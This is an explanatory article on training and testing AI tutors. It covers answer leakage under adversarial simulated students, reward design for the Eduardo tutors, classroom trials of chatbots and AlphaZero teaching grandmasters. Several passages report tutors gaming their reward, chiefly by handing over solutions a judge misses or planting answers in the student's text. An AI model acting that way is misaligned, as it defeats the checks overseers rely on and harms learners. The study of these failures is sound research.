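TutorRL's simulated student was told to cooperate, but real students often just want the answer. Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026), in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, gave tutors 240 grade-school word problems with the correct answers and told them not to reveal the answers. Simulated students then tried to get the answers through pressure and persuasion.

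| How the student pressed for the answer | TutorRL leaked | The same model before tutor training leaked |
|---|---|---|
| A language model with simple instructions to do so | 17% | 14% |
| Messages written by the researchers | 75% | 75% |
| A language model trained to do so | 83% | 82% |

With the two stronger kinds of student, TutorRL gave away the answer about as often as the original model did, but two or three turns later. Its training had rewarded restraint only with students who weren't asking it to break the rules. The low figure of 17% is also misleading, because in 66% of those conversations the student solved the problem itself, ending the conversation before the tutor had to resist for long.

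GPT-5, a much stronger model, withheld answers more reliably, although some of its hints revealed too much. Simple defences also helped. Against the trained student, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters leaked answers in 70% of conversations. This fell to 3% when the tutor had to reason about its reply before sending it, and to 4% when other programs checked the reply and rewrote it if necessary. For the smaller Qwen model, reasoning reduced leakage from 82% to 38%, and checking reduced it to 61%.

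*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower leakage rate, but it counts leaks per reply, while the TutorRL figures are per conversation. Students had up to ten attempts at each problem, and a teacher gave feedback after every wrong one. In an audit of olympiad mathematics and language puzzles, no more than 5% of any teacher's replies leaked the solution, and the rate was lower when the teacher had no access to the answer. If each reply independently had a 5% chance of leaking, a conversation with nine replies would have a 37% chance of containing at least one leak.

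Cupiał and colleagues also had students revise their answers without any feedback. On olympiad problems, this raised the share solved by 20.7 percentage points, compared with 36.9 points when each student had the best available teacher. Their measure counted a problem as solved if any of the ten attempts was right, which makes retrying look especially effective. The TutorRL experiments had no comparable group of students who kept working alone, so some of the improvement after a conversation may have come from the extra work rather than from what the tutor wrote.

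## A tutor rewarded on a new problem with its own words hidden

TutorRL earned its reward on the problem it had just discussed, while the student could still read everything the tutor had said. In October 2026, Macina and colleagues changed both conditions when they trained a family of mathematics tutors called Eduardo. Their student had to solve a problem that the conversation had not covered, and could see only its own messages. Telling the student the solution then no longer earned more reward than teaching, but it didn't earn noticeably less either, and the tutor kept doing it unless the researchers penalized it directly.

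### How the test works

The researchers built 8,671 pairs of problems. For each original problem, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a variant with new numbers or a new story but the same steps, along with an answer. Gemini then solved the variant in a fresh session without seeing that answer, and the researchers kept the variant only if the two answers matched. The student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, also attempted each problem 16 times without help, and the researchers rejected variants that were much easier or harder for it than the original.

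In one original problem, m is a root of x² − 2x − 7 = 0, and the student must find m² − 2m + 1. Since m² − 2m = 7, the answer is 8. In the variant, r is a root of x² − 5x − 4 = 0, and the student must find r² − 5r + 10, which is 14. Remembering the 8 doesn't help with the variant, but a student who saw how to find the first answer without solving for m can use the same method to find the second without solving for r.

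The student opens the conversation with its first thoughts, and the tutor can send up to 11 messages. The tutor sees only the original problem and has to work out the solution itself. Afterwards the student attempts the variant 16 times, with "(hidden)" in place of everything the tutor wrote. Macina and colleagues based the decision to hide the tutor's words on research showing that people remember more of what they work out and write themselves than of what they read.

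The reward starts from the normalized gain described earlier. For example, when asked for the sum of the prime factors of 34,034, the student began with 3 right answers out of 16. Reaching 7 out of 16 after a lesson on 85,085 would be a gain of 0.31.

The researchers then reduce any positive gain if the tutor wrote too much. Messages can run to 150 tokens (words or pieces of words) without a reduction, and the private reasoning the tutor writes before each message can run to 512. A tutor whose messages were all 300 tokens long would keep half the gain.

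### Two pass-or-fail checks

Another language model, Qwen3.6-27B, reads each finished conversation along with the correct answer and decides by majority vote whether the tutor passes two checks.

One check is for correctness. The tutor fails if it says something false, confirms a wrong step, rejects a right one, or leaves a student's mistake unaddressed at the end. It also fails if it gives the student words to repeat, which is how earlier versions got answers into the student's side of the conversation.

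The other check fails the tutor for handing over the solution, which means stating the final answer before the student does, naming the key method before the student has attempted anything, or laying out the whole solution and leaving only arithmetic. Phrasing a hint as a question doesn't excuse it, because a tutor that asks "what do you get when you factor out x?" has already chosen the step. The tutor may name a method once the student has made an attempt.

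A conversation that fails either check earns −0.2, however much the student gained. The size of this penalty needs little tuning because telling has no advantage for it to cancel. Suppose that guiding and telling both produce a gain of 0.24, and that the judge catches a share q of the conversations in which the tutor tells. The average reward for telling is then

> 0.24 × (1 − q) − 0.2 × q = 0.24 − 0.44q

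This is below 0.24 whenever the catch rate is above zero. At a catch rate of 30%, telling earns about 0.11. In the earlier example based on TutorRL, where telling raised the student's score from 50% to 90%, the same catch rate required a penalty of more than 1.33. Macina and colleagues used one setting for all their tutors, which ranged from 4 to 27 billion parameters.

### Removing one part at a time

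To find out what each part of the method did, the researchers retrained the smallest tutor with one part removed each time. They ran the full test on every version, using 494 new pairs of problems, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether the tutor had revealed the solution.

| Version of Eduardo-4B | Student's gain on the new problem | Conversations in which the tutor handed over the solution |
|---|---|---|
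| Full method | 0.25 | 31% |
| Trained without the two checks | 0.23 | 61% |
| Trained on the student's success at the tutored problem | 0.23 | 47% |
| Trained with the tutor's words visible at the test | 0.24 | 13% (unreliable) |

Without the checks, the tutor handed over the solution about twice as often, but the student's gain hardly changed. The 95% confidence intervals for the two gains, 0.21 to 0.29 and 0.20 to 0.27, overlap almost completely. The low figure in the last row is misleading. That version often used up its allowance on private reasoning, so about 27% of its messages reached the student blank and couldn't give away the solution.

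In the prime-factor problem, a solution can remain visible after the tutor's words are hidden. Suppose the tutor writes that 85,085 is 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 × 17, and the student replies, "So the factors are 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17, and they add up to 53." The test hides the tutor's message but not the student's reply. The new number, 34,034, is 2 × 7 × 11 × 13 × 17, so the student has already written down four of its five prime factors. With the quadratic equations, the student can reuse the pattern of a copied line, such as "m² − 2m is 7, so the answer is 7 + 1", with new numbers.

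Hiding the tutor's words therefore ensures that the student wrote the reasoning that remains, but the tutor may still have thought of it. The difference matters for a person because the effort of working something out helps them remember it. A frozen language model has no such memory, so a sentence in its notes is equally useful whether the model worked it out or copied it. Macina and colleagues report that their student's gain levelled off at about 0.24 either way.

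They conclude that training does not remove a behaviour that doesn't lower the reward. If telling and teaching earn the same reward, training does not push the tutor to change, and many language models start with a strong habit of telling. Qwen3-14B, the starting point for one of the Eduardo tutors, gave away the solution in 98% of conversations before training. The discount for length may even have favoured telling slightly. The version without checks averaged 398 tokens of private reasoning per message, while the full version averaged 544, just over the length at which the discount begins.

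The new problem affected whether the tutor tells, although Macina and colleagues say that the checks determine this and that the new problem and the hidden words shape how it teaches. When the researchers instead tested the student on the tutored problem during training, handovers rose from 31% under the full method to 47%, with both checks still in place. An answer copied into the student's notes can earn full marks on that test, so the tutor had more to gain from a handover that the judge missed. Some of the 31% may be handovers that Gemini recognized but the training judge would have passed.

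These results all come from one training run per version, at one model size. Macina and colleagues say the runs show which behaviour each part affects, but not that every part is necessary.

### Moves the tutor gained and lost

The reward doesn't specify any particular teaching move, so changes in the tutor's habits show which moves the training favoured. Macina and colleagues counted moves using 13 categories from *When Help is Unhelpful*. For that paper, Zhang, Ross and colleagues had experienced teachers mark important moments in real tutoring sessions. At each of these moments, a language model takes over as the tutor and continues the session with a simulated student. Macina and colleagues ran their largest tutor, Eduardo-27B, and the model it was trained from on 100 such moments, without telling either model how it would be scored.

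| Move | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Asking guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking the student to explain or justify | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Explaining, or solving the problem together | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying answers or steps | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Praising, checking in or confirming answers | 1.7% | 2.0% |

The tutor stopped explaining and supplying answers, as expected after training with the checks. But the checks don't explain why its requests for justification more than doubled, since it could have turned to hints, analogies or diagrams instead. The hidden-words test may explain the increase, because a student who is asked why will write a reason, which is still visible when the student attempts the new problem.

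In one session, the student had to say which of two number sequences was arithmetic. The untrained model explained that one added 2 each time and the other multiplied by 2, then told the student which box to tick. Eduardo asked what the key difference was, and the student gave the explanation.

The tutor's instructions during training partly account for this habit. They said that the student should make the decisions as well as the calculations, and that students remember best what they "put into their own words", which comes close to telling the tutor to ask for explanations. The reward still seems to have made the habit last, because Eduardo kept it in these sessions without those instructions.

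Guiding questions increased even more, but this is less clearly an improvement. Zhang and colleagues define these as leading questions that "funnel" the student toward an answer without requiring a justification. When a student had to continue the sequence 2, 6 by tripling, Eduardo asked what the second term was, then what the rule was, and finally what to do to 6. The student did all the arithmetic, but the tutor chose the order of the steps.

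The tutor also stopped leaving students to work alone. This move fell to 0.0% of the total, but it had never been common, making up at most about 6% of any tutor's moves in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. Ai2's *TutorMoments* (2026), a summary of that benchmark by the research institute behind it, notes that human tutors are much more likely than language models to let students work alone.

### Where the reward stops

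Macina and colleagues attribute the loss to the length of the episode, the stretch of events that a single reward covers. Good tutors gradually withdraw their help so that students learn to manage without it. The benefit appears over many problems, but Eduardo's reward was fixed after one conversation and one test.

The same thing can happen to any teacher whose reward ignores results after a fixed time. Suppose a tutor has five minutes left. It can explain one more step, which raises the score on today's test from 60% to 70%, or let the student struggle alone, which leaves today's score at 60% but raises next month's from 40% to 65%. If only today's test counts, explaining adds ten points and independent work adds none. Training will steadily remove independent work, even though it helps the student more. Blocked practice in the fractions lesson described earlier similarly raised scores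 during the lesson but lowered them on the later test.

A longer episode might not be enough to bring independent work back. A frozen student doesn't improve with practice, so working alone only produces text that it could have written during the test. The correctness check may also have discouraged independent work, since a student left alone can make a mistake that nobody addresses before the conversation ends. A designer would probably need both a longer series of problems and a student that changes with practice to make independent work worthwhile.

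Later rewards are also harder to learn from. Adak and colleagues write in their survey that a score for each message is easy to learn from but easy to game, while a delayed result measures the student's learning more closely but is noisier and harder to trace back to the message that caused it.

Encouragement stayed rare, at about 2% of moves, because the reward gave the tutor no reason to use it more or less. A discouraged child may not come back for the next lesson, but Eduardo's student always came back in exactly the same state.

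### How the tutors compare

Macina and colleagues also used the test on new problems to compare Eduardo with TutorRL and with general-purpose models. The table shows gains on the new problem and the tutored one, both with the tutor's words hidden.

| Tutor | Gain on the new problem | Gain on the tutored problem | Solution handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eduardo-27B | 0.29 | 0.46 | 9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, its starting model | 0.22 | 0.44 | 9% |
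| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.24 | 0.46 | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.21 | 0.41 | 5% |
| Eduardo-14B | 0.21 | 0.43 | 32% |
| Qwen3-14B, its starting model | 0.19 | 0.20 | 98% |
| TutorRL-7B | 0.13 | 0.22 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its starting model | 0.14 | 0.18 | 93% |

TutorRL did no better on new problems than the model it started from, although its original test had shown a clear improvement. The 83% is also much higher than the 5% to 25% leakage its developers reported for the versions trained with a penalty. The developers' judge used a more lenient definition of leakage, which probably explains part of the difference.

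Eduardo-27B has the largest gain on the new problem, but it had trained for this task with the same student, while both were new to the other tutors. It hands over solutions at least as often as its starting model does. The two smallest Eduardo tutors hand over solutions in 25% to 31% of conversations, several times as often as the Gemini models.

Macina and colleagues measured gains between 0.19 and 0.29 for every competent tutor. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-14B gained 0.21 and 0.19, a difference well within the margin of error, although one handed over the solution in 5% of conversations and the other in 98%. (Many of Qwen3-14B's conversations were cut off for length, so its gain may be somewhat understated.) The student's score on the new problem therefore doesn't show which of these tutors had left the work to the student.

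Much of the gain may come from the student's own attempts during the conversation rather than from tutoring, as Macina and colleagues infer. Before training, the model behind Eduardo-4B sent blank messages 70% of the time, and its student still gained 0.10. TutorRL's student gained only 0.13, even though most of TutorRL's messages were intact. A comparison with a student working alone would directly measure how much of the gain comes from the student's own attempts.

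Gains on the tutored problem distinguish the untrained tutors better. Qwen3-14B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which nearly always gave away the solution, gained about 0.2, while tutors that seldom did gained more than 0.4. Hiding the tutor's words apparently hurt models that stated the solution in their own messages. But the version of Eduardo-4B trained without the checks gained 0.38 on the tutored problem, even though it gave away the solution in 61% of conversations. This would make sense if it had learned to get the solution into the student's messages, although the models also differ in other ways.

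### Other students and other judges

The student's gain is a poor way to rank tutors, so Macina and colleagues rely more on benchmarks with different students and judges. One of these, *MathTutorBench* (2025), is a set of tests for mathematics tutors. It includes a small model trained to score how well a message supports a student without doing the work for them. The researchers stopped real tutoring conversations in the middle, had each tutor write the next message, and used the model's scores to compare it with the human teacher's message.

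On MathDial, a collection of conversations, the scorer rated Eduardo-27B's message above the human teacher's 89% of the time, up from 82% before training and higher than for any other tutor tested. Eduardo-4B, the smallest version, rose from 30% to 78%. On another collection, from the learning platform Eedi, Eduardo-27B fell from 84% to 82%. Removing parts of the training method affected these rates more than it had affected the student's gain. Eduardo-4B's 78% on MathDial fell to 65% without the checks, 65% without hiding the tutor's words and 56% without the new problem.

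These results show that the tutor's new habits extended beyond conversations with one student, but the benchmark is less independent than it sounds. Macina, Kapur and Sachan helped create it. As Zhang and colleagues point out, its scorer was trained to rate support above giving away the answer, which is also what Eduardo's handover check requires. A tutor trained on one should therefore do well on the other, even if students learn no more.

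In Zhang and colleagues' own benchmark, TutorMoments, the judge decides whether the tutor supported a struggling student, pushed a student who was ready for harder thinking, and avoided helping too much. Without guidance on these criteria, Eduardo-27B scored 0.96 for support and 0.76 for avoiding too much help, the highest of the five models tested. On pushing students it scored 0.44, just behind Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.48. When the instructions explained the criteria, Claude rose to 0.92 on pushing students and Eduardo only to 0.67. Good instructions therefore got more of this behaviour from a leading model than training got from Eduardo, although Eduardo used far less private reasoning per message.

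Scores on this benchmark depend heavily on the simulated student and the judge. In Zhang and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.8 without guidance scored 0.62 for support, 0.21 for pushing students and 0.46 for avoiding too much help. Macina and colleagues gave the same model 0.83, 0.48 and 0.67, but they used a different simulated student, a different judge and 100 moments instead of 520. Scores can therefore be compared within each study but not between the two.

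### One frozen student

Eduardo learned to teach a single language model, in mathematics only. Macina and colleagues wanted the student to make genuine errors, so they chose not to have it act confused. But its errors are those of a language model, which has no childhood misconceptions and doesn't lose track of a long calculation the way a person does. The tutor may have become good at fixing this student's particular weaknesses, and the researchers suggest training with a variety of students.

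Making a simulated student resemble a child is difficult. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated replies with what real middle-school pupils wrote at the same points in online tutoring sessions. When a pupil had made a mistake, GPT-4.1 instructed to behave like a student made the same mistake about 2% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that plays Eduardo's student, did so only about 7% of the time, even after training on real pupils' messages.

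The chess tutor that Yang and colleagues trained had a more realistic simulated student than this one, but a weaker test. Their simulator learned from real players' records, so its mistakes are closer to those people make. But the reward depends on whether the simulated player finds a better move in the same position, right after reading the tutor's advice, so a tutor could earn the reward by naming the move.

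Macina and colleagues have released their code, problems and trained tutors, so other researchers can repeat the removals with more runs or another student. No replication or published reply seems to have appeared by early December 2026. An experiment with people is also missing, and it would be more important than a replication. The student in these experiments had no memory, so copying an answer had the same value as working it out. Testing a class of children a week after tutoring could show how much the two differ for students who can remember.

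## What human students can do once the AI tutor is removed

Unlike Eduardo's frozen student, people remember their lessons, so a tutor that raises their scores while it is available may leave them better or worse off afterwards. Researchers have tested this in randomized trials by teaching people with an AI and then taking it away. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports one such trial with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey.

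### Practice with a chatbot, then an exam without it

The trial ran in about fifty mathematics classes in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without notes or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, so the exam tested near transfer. Both practice and exam counted toward students' grades.

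The researchers randomly assigned classes to three kinds of practice. Some students had only their textbook and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a plain chat window connected to OpenAI's GPT-4, which was told to help the student solve the problem. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but gave it teachers' solutions, a list of common mistakes, and an instruction to give hints and never the full solution.

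| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The score for each chatbot group is the textbook group's average plus the estimated effect of that chatbot. Compared with the textbook group, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, but its effect on exam scores was close to zero, with a margin of error of about two and a half points.

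Practice accuracy measured what a student and a chatbot could produce together, and the student's contribution can be very small. In the first session, 38% of students' opening messages to GPT Base repeated the text of the question and 29% asked for the answer. When Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it answered correctly 51% of the time.

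On problems where GPT Base often used a wrong method, students using it did worse in practice, but the researchers found no extra loss on the matching exam problems. If students had learned the wrong method, they should have done worse on those too. Arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as faulty reasoning did, even though high-school students should find arithmetic errors easier to catch. Both patterns suggest that students copied answers without reading the working. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers did not randomize which problems the chatbot got wrong.

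A more accurate chatbot might have widened the gap between practice and exam results. For problems that GPT Base always answered correctly, the researchers' estimates imply a gain in practice of 36 points, about as large as GPT Tutor's, and no gain on the exam.

It is harder to explain why GPT Tutor didn't help on the exam. Its students sent more messages, and by the fourth session their most common opening message was an attempt at the answer. But its instructions let it give the next step as part of a hint, and required it to tell students whether an answer was right. So a student could reach a solution by guessing, checking and asking for one step at a time, and none of that help was available during the exam.

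### Tutors that did better

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) reports a better result with a tutor built for a Harvard physics course. The trial split 194 students into two groups, and each group had one lesson with the AI tutor and one in class. The class was a demanding comparison because students worked on problems with their peers and got feedback from the instructor after they had struggled for a while. The AI tutor used the same activities and the feedback notes that Kestin had prepared for the class, and it was instructed to have students try a problem before it revealed the answer.

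The public broadcaster KQED reported that students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) notes in a review of the evidence that these gains were immediate. They therefore don't show how much students retained. Part of the tutor's advantage may also come from the individual feedback it gave each student, which a class can't provide.

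*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) tested whether tutoring on one topic helps with the next. In the trial, 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools answered multiple-choice mathematics questions on Eedi's platform. Students who got the first question of a unit wrong received either a prewritten hint or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person or LearnLM, and a person checked each of LearnLM's messages before the student saw it. The students then tried the same question again, and later went on to a unit that built on the first.

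| Help after a mistake | Same question, second try | First question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|
| Prewritten hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, supervised | 93.0% | 66.2% |

On a second try at the same question, students who had worked with LearnLM were almost 28 percentage points ahead of those who had read a hint. On the next unit, they were 10 points ahead of the hint group, and students who had worked with a human tutor were 4.5 points ahead of it. Most of LearnLM's advantage on the repeated question did not carry over to new material. Its 5.5-point lead over human tutors is uncertain, with a 95% credible interval from −1.4 to 12.4. Because people supervised every message, the trial doesn't show how well LearnLM would have done alone.

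The supervising tutors sent about three-quarters of LearnLM's messages unchanged. They most often stepped in to adjust the pace, because LearnLM kept asking questions after a student had lost patience. One tutor described students who had found the answer and, when asked to explain it, replied, "Can I go now?" A frozen simulated student never asks to leave, so training on one doesn't teach an AI tutor when to stop.

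*Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026) reports a much larger trial with a broader test, involving 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers in half the classes were to build half of their lessons around Guided Learning, a tutoring mode of Google's Gemini. In those lessons, teachers set the goals, had pairs of students work with Gemini, and then led a discussion. An outside organization wrote the final test to match the curriculum and scored it without knowing which classes had used Gemini.

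Classes with Gemini scored 0.26 standard deviations higher, enough to move a student from the 50th to about the 60th percentile, though the estimate is uncertain, with a range of 0.03 to 0.49. These classes also differed in using devices, working in pairs and following a new lesson plan, so Gemini's own contribution is unclear. Stronger students gained more. Assuming a linear trend, a student who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, and a student who started equally far below average gained about 0.06. A tutor rewarded for the average score could get the same reward for this uneven gain as for an equal gain for everyone.

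A trial in science classes in England found a similar benefit. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), students who revised with an AI tutor called Medly scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than those who revised as usual. However, 31% of the 929 students who took the first test did not take the last one, and dropout was higher in the group without Medly.

### A test one week later

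Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, studied an ordinary chatbot. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Half could use AI, and about 70% of those did. Everyone then took a test without help. About a week later, the students took a longer test, which they had not been told to expect, and wrote a second essay, again without help.

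On the first test, students with access to AI scored 7.2 points above the other group's 56.3%. A week later, they scored 3.9 points above the other group's 50.0%. This second lead was 0.21 standard deviations and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Cheating may explain some of the first lead, about a fifth by the researchers' estimate, because students with AI broke the test rules more often. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

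The researchers also read the students' conversations with ChatGPT. Of those who used it, 61% had it explain things, 9% had it do the work, and 27% did both. Students who had it do the work handed in first essays that graders rated 1.5 standard deviations above those of the group without AI, but their second essays, written alone, were 0.14 standard deviations below that group's. By the study's percentages, only about seven students had it do the work, and they chose for themselves how to use the chatbot.

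Contractor and Reyes summarize experiments that found a similar gap between assisted and unaided work among people learning to program. Bassner and colleagues gave programming students in Munich a Java exercise with ChatGPT, with an AI tutor designed to guide them, or with no AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise than the group without AI, but neither showed more learning on a supervised test. Kazemitabaar and colleagues gave 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 ten sessions of Python. Those with an AI code generator were 1.67 standard deviations ahead of the others during training, but did about as well as them on a test immediately afterwards. Shen and Tamkin had professional developers learn an unfamiliar library, and those who used AI scored substantially worse than those who didn't on a later test without AI.

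Finished work can hide for years whether students practised alongside AI or had it do the exercises for them. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 people on Codeforces, a programming contest website that doesn't enforce any limit on AI use, and compared their records with who got into two international contests that supervise contestants and ban AI. The results are consistent with the supervised contests admitting the first group and excluding the second, although the two groups' online results could look alike. Nobody assigned these people to a way of practising, so other differences between them may also matter.

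Contractor and Reyes calculate an average benefit of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 experiments that compared students who had used AI with students who had not, on a test taken without it. Individual results range from a loss of 0.19, for students who used GPT Base, to a gain of 0.86, for engineering students who followed a structured set of prompts. They also found six experiments that gave students the same AI but steered only some of them toward using it to learn. In four of these, including the Turkish trial, the steered students did better on later tests than those who used it as they liked.

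### What students think they have learned

After each exam in Turkey, Bastani and colleagues asked students how much they had learned and how well they had done. GPT Base students did not think they had learned less or done worse than the textbook group, although their scores were lower. GPT Tutor students thought they had done better on the exam, but they had not. Both chatbot groups were also willing to give up more exam time for AI help than the textbook group was, about two minutes more for GPT Base and four for GPT Tutor.

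At Middlebury, students made the opposite mistake. Those with AI scored higher on the first test but rated their knowledge no higher than those without it. When researchers later asked how much AI affected their own test scores, students without access guessed that it would have added 25.5 points, while those with access guessed 3.0, close to the measured effect of 3.9. Some experience with AI may have made the Middlebury students' expectations more realistic, but it did not do so for students in Turkey.

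A designer therefore can't replace the test with a question about how much students feel they learned. In the Turkish trial, a reward based on that question would have been higher for GPT Tutor than for the textbook, even though students did equally well on the exam after using either.

### Which score to reward

None of the AI tutors in these trials learned from the scores of the students it taught. The Turkish and Harvard researchers wrote instructions for an existing model, and Google had adapted LearnLM to experts' ideas of good teaching. The trials show how people respond to particular tutors, not what a tutor would learn to do if it tried thousands of lessons on people and kept whatever raised their scores. The nearest human evidence comes from practice schedules tuned on students' results. Chung and colleagues recently extended that work to a high-school Python course where an AI tutor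 adapted the order and difficulty of the problems.

The trials do help a designer choose what to reward, because their tests differ in how much they ask of the student.

| Trial | Unaided test | New material | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish high school | Exam after practice | Similar problems | None |
| Harvard physics | Test on the lesson | Same topic | None |
| Eedi | First question of the next unit | New, related topic | No fixed delay |
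| Sierra Leone | Outside test after eight weeks | Whole curriculum | No fixed delay |
| Middlebury | Test and essay | New questions, same topic | One week |

A tutor rewarded for practice scores would learn to act like GPT Base or GPT Tutor, whichever its designers allowed. Rewarding it for a student's second try at the same question would count gains that mostly don't carry over to the next unit. Rewarding it for scores on an unaided exam avoids the problem with practice scores, and the exam is more demanding if it covers new topics and comes after a delay. Of these trials, only Middlebury's measured retention after a set delay and only Eedi's tested whether help with one topic carried over to the next, so none did both.

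The tutor also must not learn what is on the test. *StudentBench* (2026) found equivalent gains from AI and human tutors on material for the GRE, a graduate admissions exam. Its AI tutors never saw the final test and were told not to speculate about it. Keeping the test hidden is easier in a single trial than over a long period of training, when a tutor could infer the questions from the rewards its lessons earned.

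Even a good exam doesn't measure every effect of an AI tutor. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that people who had worked with AI scored lower and gave up more readily once they had to work alone. Rewarding a tutor only for students' correct answers would not train it to protect their persistence unless the test was long or hard enough that giving up lowered their scores.

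Training on human scores would also be slow. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 400 students per tutor to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which is roughly the average benefit of AI over no AI. Two versions of the same tutor would probably differ by less. But Eduardo's training could draw on thousands of simulated lessons.

### Whether people still need to work unaided

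One might object that these exams test the wrong thing, because adults will have AI at work. Judged by how well students did with AI, both Turkish chatbots were a success. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that typing has reduced the need for handwriting and that calculators have reduced the need for arithmetic. But they argue that a calculator can be trusted, whereas GPT-4 was often wrong and students either could not find its mistakes or did not try. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Hamsa Bastani said that people who use AI as a crutch may never build the skills they need to use it well.

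This reply has become weaker for school mathematics since 2023, because newer models make far fewer mistakes, but it is stronger for work that has no answer key. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft and concluded that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, which leaves the judging to the developers. The conclusion is based on what developers wrote about their work, not on a test of how many errors they caught.

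Checking an answer can also take less skill than finding it. Someone who can't solve x² − 5x − 14 = 0 can still confirm that 7 is a solution, since 49 − 35 − 14 = 0. But the same check won't reveal that an AI has left out the other solution, −2. Noticing that requires knowing that such an equation can have two solutions, which is part of knowing how to solve it.

The exams in these trials asked students to produce answers, so they measure only indirectly how well students check answers. To reward a tutor for teaching students to check an AI's work, a designer could give them sound and faulty solutions to new problems and score how well they tell the two apart without help.

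## Chess grandmasters taught by AlphaZero

The students in those trials were learning material that their teachers already knew. In chess, computers play better than any person, so a program might teach even experts something new. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), using a DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. They searched AlphaZero for ideas missing from human games and taught those ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world championship title holders.

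The researchers generated many possible lessons and kept those that made a student network more accurate. This selection replaced the training that tutors like Eduardo received, since AlphaZero was never trained to teach.

### Finding an idea inside the network

AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network estimates who is winning and which moves look promising, and a search program uses those estimates to explore possible continuations. For each position, every layer of the network computes a long list of activations. Schut and colleagues assumed that a chess concept corresponds to a direction in these activations. A direction is a list of weights, v, that turns a position's activations, z, into a score:

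> score = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + vₙzₙ

The researchers found directions without naming a concept in advance by comparing plans. For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose and lines it had explored but rated worse. They looked for weights that gave the chosen line a higher score at every step, or a lower one if the plan was meant to avoid something. Many sets of weights can do this, so they picked the one with the smallest total size, which tends to leave most weights at zero.

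Suppose a layer has only three activations. The preferred line produces the activations (2, 1, 5) and (3, 1, 4), and a worse line produces (1, 1, 5) and (1, 2, 4). The weights (1, 0, 0) separate the two, giving the preferred line scores of 2 and 3 and the worse line scores of 1 and 1.

To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, the researchers used positions where two of its versions disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated only 75 points higher, enough to score about 61% in games between them. The researchers also focused on two late layers in which AlphaZero's games produced more varied activations than grandmasters' games did. In one of these layers, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games.

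### Filtering for teachability and novelty

Most of the directions found this way were useless for teaching because they represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To test a candidate, the researchers collected prototypes, positions where the same weights separate AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one. They randomly split these into training and test sets.

The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved partway through training, that chose the same move as its teacher on fewer than 20% of the test positions. The researchers trained it to match the teacher's move probabilities on the training prototypes, then measured how often the two agreed on the test prototypes. For comparison, they trained another copy of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

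Students that trained on prototypes improved faster. After 50 passes through a small set, they reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. But they also improved more than the comparison students on random positions, so the prototypes may have been good general training as well as training in one concept.

The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. For the novelty filter, the researchers tried to rebuild each remaining candidate from the main directions in human games, and then from the same number of directions in AlphaZero's games. They kept a candidate only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Out of 10,000 candidates, about 240 would pass the teachability filter and about 175 would pass both.

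"Novel" here means that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than it fits a sample of human games. A grandmaster might understand such a concept but seldom have a chance to play it. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that a concept can count as novel when it combines familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way.

### Testing the grandmasters

Each grandmaster saw four positions for each of three or four concepts and tried to find the best continuation. They next studied the same positions alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, and then tried to solve new positions for the same concepts. The researchers assigned positions at random to the first and last stages. They never named or described a concept, so the grandmasters were taught only through worked examples.

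| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after it, on new positions | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
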